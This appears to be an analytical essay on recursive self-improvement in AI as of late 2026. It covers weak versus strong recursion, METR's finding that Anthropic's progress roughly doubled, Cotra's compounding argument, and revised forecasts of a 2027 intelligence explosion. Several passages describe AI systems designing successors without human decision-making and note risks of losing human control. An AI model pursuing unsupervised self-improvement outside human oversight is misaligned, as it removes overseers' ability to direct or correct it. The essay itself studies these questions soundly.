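Ball distinguished weak from strong recursion by asking who decides what the AI works on. METR had measured faster progress on "well-specified tasks", and he suspected that people had usually specified them. He saw plenty of evidence of weak recursion at the leading companies and almost none of strong recursion.

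In *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, a short November 2026 post introducing a video, Woodhouse reasons that if Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, the company had "largely met its own definition" of recursive self-improvement. But the pace could double while people still made every important decision, so doubling alone doesn't meet the definition in *When AI builds itself*. Woodhouse may have been thinking of a different threshold, the one in Anthropic's safety policy for how much AI has accelerated progress. Either way, a doubled pace fits two years of progress into one, which is less than the three that Davidson and Houlden used as their lower mark.

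The distinction also matters for policy. Ball supports laws to keep people in control of how companies develop AI, which would rule out unsupervised strong recursion. For weak recursion, he prefers audits, public reports of worrying incidents, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because safety researchers depend on AI too. His employer would benefit from that conclusion, which is a reason to examine his argument closely, but it could still be right.

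One problem is that automation comes in degrees. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Ball's terms and warns of possible "fully strong recursive self-improvement" in 2027. The word "fully" suggests that self-improvement could also be less than fully strong, for example if an AI planned and ran a project but a person still approved the budget, possibly long after they had stopped understanding the work.

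"Weak" and "strong" also describe who is in charge, not how fast AI improves. Ball thinks weak recursion could produce the most rapid progress yet and make AI considerably more dangerous. Strong recursion might be slow. Naam's classification allows for this, with several types in which AI becomes more autonomous but still faces diminishing returns, and a separate type for a runaway loop. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, a 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, likewise considers how much people are still involved separately from what the system improves. It finds that industry already uses self-refinement that eventually levels off, while open-ended self-improvement is still limited by computing power and the ability to check results against reality.

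An AI that ran its own research with an *r* of ½ would count as strong recursion, but each doubling would take twice as long as the last. Ball would call it weak recursion if people still made a tenth of the decisions and AI did everything else almost instantly, even though research could then go nearly ten times as fast as before.

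## 2026, recursive self-improvement as a news story

CNBC's 2023 guide to AI vocabulary included "fast takeoff" and "foom". A similar guide from October 2026, CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*, has an entry for "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) but none for "fast takeoff", "foom", "hard takeoff" or "intelligence explosion". It does include "gradual disempowerment", in which AI displaces most human labour and decision-making.

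RSI is in some ways a better term for news than foom. It refers to a mechanism, so reporters can use it without implying any speed, date or ending, and readers are less likely to think it means humanity has lost, which is how CNBC explained foom. But the term doesn't specify how much of the work people still do, and journalists differed on that.

### With people or without them

In May, Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) cited Good's prediction of an "intelligence explosion" and added that this "recursive self-improvement" might already be under way, since AI had played a part in designing AI for years. That equates the self-improvement loop with the runaway growth it might cause, so a reader could easily conclude that an explosion had begun. The item then qualified this, noting that humans were "still in the loop" and that "true self-improving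 systems" were yet to come, though a researcher expected them soon.

The CBS News entry on RSI uses the term in at least two senses. It defines RSI as when an AI model "can improve itself or build its successor", which doesn't mention people. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrote the program around its language model in 2025, arguably met the first half of that definition. But the entry also reports Anthropic's view that nobody has achieved RSI, which is true in Anthropic's much stricter sense, and cites OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher that would work under human supervision.

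In November, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gave the strict definition and nothing else.

| Source | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor, May | Takes part in designing AI | Stay "in the loop", for now |
| CBS News, October | Improves itself or builds its successor | Not specified |
| The Indian Express, November | Designs and develops its own successor | Nothing |

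Suppose an AI writes all of a company's code and runs all its experiments, but people decide which experiments are worth running. This company has had RSI for some time by Semafor's looser usage. It doesn't have RSI yet by the Indian Express' definition, and may never have it if the company or a government insists on keeping people in charge.

The Indian Express also called RSI a key indicator of AGI, which it described as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. The link is plausible, since research draws on many abilities, but either could exist without the other. A system could be excellent at AI research, where a computer can check many of the results, and still be bad at running a law firm. A company could also have AGI and choose not to let it design anything unsupervised. CBS's glossary quotes Jensen Huang as saying "I think we've achieved AGI". A few entries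 later it reports that RSI hasn't happened, which is consistent with Huang's claim only if AGI can exist without RSI.

The glossary's RSI entry does address speed, by citing witnesses at a New York City Council hearing on AI safety. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the council that RSI could "quickly yield AIs that are intelligent beyond our comprehension". Kokotajlo thought companies should not be allowed to pursue RSI, but that if they did, the process should go more slowly. Turner's "quickly" is not part of the glossary's definition, and Kokotajlo's fallback makes sense only if RSI can happen at different speeds.

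### Twenty-five experts

Semafor's May item also reported a survey of 25 AI experts from the previous year. Of these, 23 thought an intelligence explosion could follow if machines took over AI research, and 20 described that kind of automation as a "severe and urgent" risk. Semafor didn't name the survey, but it was probably Field, Douglas and Krueger's interviews, which match the year and the number of people.

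If so, "survey" is a slight overstatement for 25 conversations, which are too few to establish what the field as a whole believes. Semafor's sentence also leaves out the interviewees' disagreement about when an explosion might happen and how quickly, even though 23 of them accepted that one "could".

A reader may have filled the gap with "urgent". That word doesn't have to mean the explosion is close, though it sounds that way. Someone who in 2025 expected an explosion in 2040, and thought the necessary treaties would take 15 years to negotiate, should have called the risk urgent then.

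### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For most of 2026, the public had to rely largely on AI companies for evidence about how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR, an outside group, supplied some on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a little-known site, the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

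The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is built from many benchmark tests. METR compared how quickly the index had risen since October 2025 with how quickly it rose before then. In the estimates below, 1 means no change in speed.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
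| The index under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgment for October 2026 | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

If the figure is 1.9, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in a year, but if it is 1.1, the company made only about 13 months' worth and there is little extra progress to explain.

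The two widest ranges in the table are easy to confuse with the confidence interval, which covers only the statistical uncertainty within one method of analysis. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgment by people who had also seen much other evidence and disagreed among themselves. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), labels that range a confidence interval, which makes it sound more like a calculation than it was.

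The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with a simple doubling. Bot Mutiny lists two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low. In the second case, some of the apparent progress would be a correction. For example, if an old model scored 100 but should have scored 110, ten of the points gained since then would not be progress.

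Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's 1.9 is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because METR included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and puts the end of their training between July and October. Mowshowitz writes that, looking only at public models, one could argue that there had been a single step up with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, and one unusually good model adds another 15. The index rises 30 points that year, which looks like a doubled rate, but the next year it rises only 15 again. The unreleased models continue the steeper line, which makes this explanation less likely, although the public can't examine them.

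### How much of it is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed a lot when it began in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them. According to Bot Mutiny, METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Some researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might.

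METR therefore did not find RSI by the Indian Express' definition, though it clearly did by Ord's broad one, and it found weak recursion in Ball's terms.

The most striking number in the coverage, and one of the least reliable, comes from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae adds that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing its small sample, its framing and METR's own research on how badly people judge such things.

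METR disclosed that Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap" and make the dangers worse.

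This argument is reasonable, but it is also very convenient for a company about to sell shares to the public. The evidence most useful for checking METR's conclusion may well also be the most useful for copying Anthropic. Outsiders can compare the benchmark estimate with other published scores, but they have to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust.

That trust has some basis. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice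 as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of that report. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just under 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was accurate but less informative than "roughly 2" would have been.

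Bot Mutiny also reports some problems with the process. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies later if it criticised redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

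### Twice as fast as what?

News reports mostly got the number right. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quoted METR's plainest version of it, that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in a year as in the previous two. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* added that the acceleration might apply only to "well-specified tasks" that a machine can grade, and not to messier ones. For example, an AI could double its rate of improvement at passing programming tests without improving any faster at deciding which program a customer needs.

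Their opening sentence, which several outlets reprinted, is less precise. It describes Anthropic as "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly", which readers could easily take to mean that new models come out twice as often. Thomas corrects this reading in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, where he advises anyone who sees the number to ask what has doubled. He tells French readers that the figure compares two speeds, and that it doesn't show how much time each team saves or when the next Claude will be released.

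Infobae's headline translates as "Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI", and several English headlines likewise pair the acceleration with Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, published on 12 September 2026. METR measured progress from October 2025 to October 2026, so about eleven of the twelve months came before his call. The measurement is therefore poor evidence about whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards.

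### Why a doubled rate isn't an explosion

Imagine that a benchmark index used to rise 15 points a year and has just risen 30. These invented futures all begin with the same year:

| What happens next | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The burst ends | 30 | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| The doubled rate lasts | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| The rate doubles every year | 30 | 60 | 120 | 210 |

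Only the last row looks much like an intelligence explosion. In the middle row, AI has made research permanently faster, which is very important, but the speed-up doesn't keep growing. One year at twice the old rate fits all three rows, so we can't tell from it which row a company is in.

In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as years of advances in months or less, but this doesn't settle the matter. Read literally, the definition might just cover two years of progress in twelve months, which is twice the previous pace. Three years of progress in six months would be six times the previous pace. The paper's title also begins with "What if", so it doesn't claim that the explosion has started.

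*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of a METR text, includes METR's warning that the lack of visible bottlenecks creates a substantial risk of further acceleration. METR found no sign that algorithms, data or computing power would stop progress within twelve months, but it was not confident in this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. It said it might have underestimated the speed-up, for reasons including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. It might also have overestimated the speed-up by giving too little weight to causes other than AI, or by measuring against a period in which Anthropic's progress was unusually slow.

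In an introduction to the repost, the publisher Patrick Wood writes that his own "AI capability multiplier" had been doubling every 3.1 months, and that he has shortened this to 3.0 because of METR's report. Something that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year, whereas METR had estimated that a rate doubled once. Wood also observes that the report mentions acceleration 153 times, but this count is not evidence for his figure or METR's.

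A total's growth rate can also rise when none of its parts is growing any faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of AI companies' revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate moved towards Anthropic's as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

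With invented figures, suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold:

| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | – |
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.1-fold |
| 2 | 123 | 100 | 223 | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | 429 | 1,000 | 1,429 | 6.4-fold |

Neither company has accelerated. Todd's key question was whether Anthropic could keep up its tenfold growth once it made up most of the total. If it could, AI revenue as a whole would be growing faster than before. METR's main estimate isn't affected by the mix of companies because it follows only one, but for the same reason it can't show that the whole industry has sped up.

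METR's doubling doesn't refute Naam's objection that the loop is still far too weak to sustain itself, because AI could double the effect of people's work and the multiplier could then stay at two.

### Cotra's "if"

The day after METR published, Ajeya Cotra argued that the multiplier would probably rise. Her post is subtitled "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

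Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the point that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than two. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI's ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Training compute didn't start growing faster, so better algorithms must account for all the extra speed. They would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Since it is uncertain how much of the speed-up comes from AI, she uses 2 to 3.
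2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and also computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast without extra computing power requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To sustain the new pace for several months, the gain in labour has to keep growing, and by now it may be about tenfold.

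The arithmetic in the first step is easy to reconstruct. Let *s* be the share of the old growth that came from algorithms, and *x* the factor by which algorithmic progress has to speed up. With the contribution of training compute unchanged, doubling the total requires

(1 − s) + s · x = 2, so x = (1 + s) / s.

If algorithms used to supply half of the growth, *x* is 3. If they supplied two thirds, it is 2.5.

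The second step uses a Cobb–Douglas model, in which the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. If computing power stays fixed, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. This is a strong assumption, and Cotra acknowledges that the model is very simple. Giving labour a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5 would lower her range from 4–9 to about 3–5, while a weight of 0.4 would raise it to about 6–16.

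Cotra compares tenfold labour to putting each researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, rather than giving each one a team of ten. She finds it striking that the result is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weak evidence, given METR's assessment of those reports and how easily a different weight for labour would have removed it.

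The model also gives a reason to doubt a runaway. If doubling overall progress took ten times the labour, research responds rather weakly to extra labour. Another tenfold increase would make the discovery of algorithms only about 3.2 times faster, before accounting for the growing scarcity of easy ideas. The weak response that makes the present gain in labour look enormous also limits the effect of future gains. Compounding is still possible, because the gain in labour could itself grow very quickly.

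Cotra thinks it reasonable to expect better AI to speed researchers up more and more. Suppose progress runs at twice its old pace for three months, then at 4, 8 and 16 times the old pace for three months each. That would fit seven and a half years of ordinary progress into one year, compared with two if the pace stayed at twice the old one. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much her subtitle depends on the word "if". The word "naive" is also a warning, and a news report that Cotra predicts superintelligence within a year would leave out both words.

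Cotra also concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which the company had told prospective investors it "may imminently meet". The threshold requires overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. She may be right, but the threshold refers to the *fastest* earlier rate, and METR had considered that its comparison period might have been unusually slow. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

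Specialists disagreed about whether this was news. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, and was puzzled that METR's staff were, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its document for Opus 5.5. He thought outsiders should have given more weight to people inside the companies, who had been describing short timelines for some time. His argument about what people should have expected is persuasive, but those insiders work for companies that benefit when investors believe them.

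### When evidence about speed changes a date

The current pace of AI progress helps predict when takeoff will start, but how long takeoff would last does not. METR measured how quickly AI was improving while it still could not replace human researchers, and that pace affects how soon it will be able to. Someone who knows how far away a milestone is, and learns that the pace of progress towards it has doubled, should expect it sooner.

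Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised their dates several times on evidence of this kind. In January, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that their new model predicted a delay of about three years, with superintelligence in 2034. A three-year delay from the end of 2027 would reach only the end of 2030, so the new model probably also allowed more time between milestones. The story presented the whole change as a delay, and readers would have had to compare the dates themselves to notice that the pace might have changed too.

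In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events, and found that progress had gone at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. If it continued at that pace, they calculated, the takeoff that the scenario had placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The calculation stretches the whole calendar, beginning with the scenario's publication in April 2025:

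| Pace compared with the scenario | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 | About 1 year |
| 75% | About August 2027 | Autumn 2028 | A little over 1 year |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 | About 1½ years |

They later raised their estimate to 75 percent, and the dates in that row are a rough calculation from it. A single measurement of pace changes both the arrival date and the length of takeoff only because the method assumes that AI will stay equally far behind the scenario throughout. Progress could instead lag until machines took over the research and then catch up.

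Two months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier. It forecast when there would be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for their work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the length of task AI could complete, as measured by METR, had been doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5, as he had assumed. Over two years, that is 64-fold growth instead of about 21-fold. He had also become more impressed with Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the task length that he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. Lowering that requirement would bring the date forward even if AI progress did not speed up.

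*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, reported only slightly shorter timelines. The large revision followed METR's assessment. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed AI development much. The term roughly means an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

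They estimated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. That is about what one gets by crediting AI with four fifths of a doubling, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. They then tried several ways of turning this and other evidence into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rate of progress in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
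| Continue the growth in staff's reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Continue the rise in how much each index point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain a runaway | Sometime in 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

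The top row is the clearest example of the pace of progress justifying a change of date. It assumes no further acceleration from automation, so someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible could still accept it. It requires only that the recent pace continues and that the finishing line is in roughly the right place. The bottom two rows and Cotra's "within a year" also require assumptions about feedback.

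Most of these dates are close together, but the methods behind the six rows are not fully independent. Nearly all draw on evidence from one company, and some of that evidence comes from the same staff polls that METR distrusted. The full model gives later dates when the group adds the condition that AI was speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May.

Before November, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave a chance of under 4 percent that a 1.7-fold speed-up would happen by that month. When a measurement is that surprising, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose someone starts with a 4 percent belief in such a speed-up, and thinks METR would report one 80 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, they should raise their belief to 25 percent, a very large increase that still leaves the speed-up less likely than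 not. A reader who trusted METR more, or had found the old model less convincing, would end up with a much higher figure. Keeping only the cases in which the speed-up is 1.7 makes no allowance for an error in the measurement, though the group's overall forecasts may do so. The group wrote that it had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to affect the main conclusions.

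According to Lifland and colleagues, the current acceleration from AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Yet in July the scenario's numerical predictions were coming true at only 75 percent of the expected pace. Both can be true because they measure different things at different times. AI may be contributing more to research than the scenario supposed, even though other quantities have grown more slowly. But someone could quote the first figure to show that *AI 2027* was doing well, or the second to show that it was doing badly.

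The rest of the November update's title is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". But its forecasters put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. The forecasters also called for a pause in development or a much slower pace. If governments or companies agreed to either, the superhuman researcher might not appear until the 2030s, even if METR had correctly measured how fast Anthropic was moving in October 2026.
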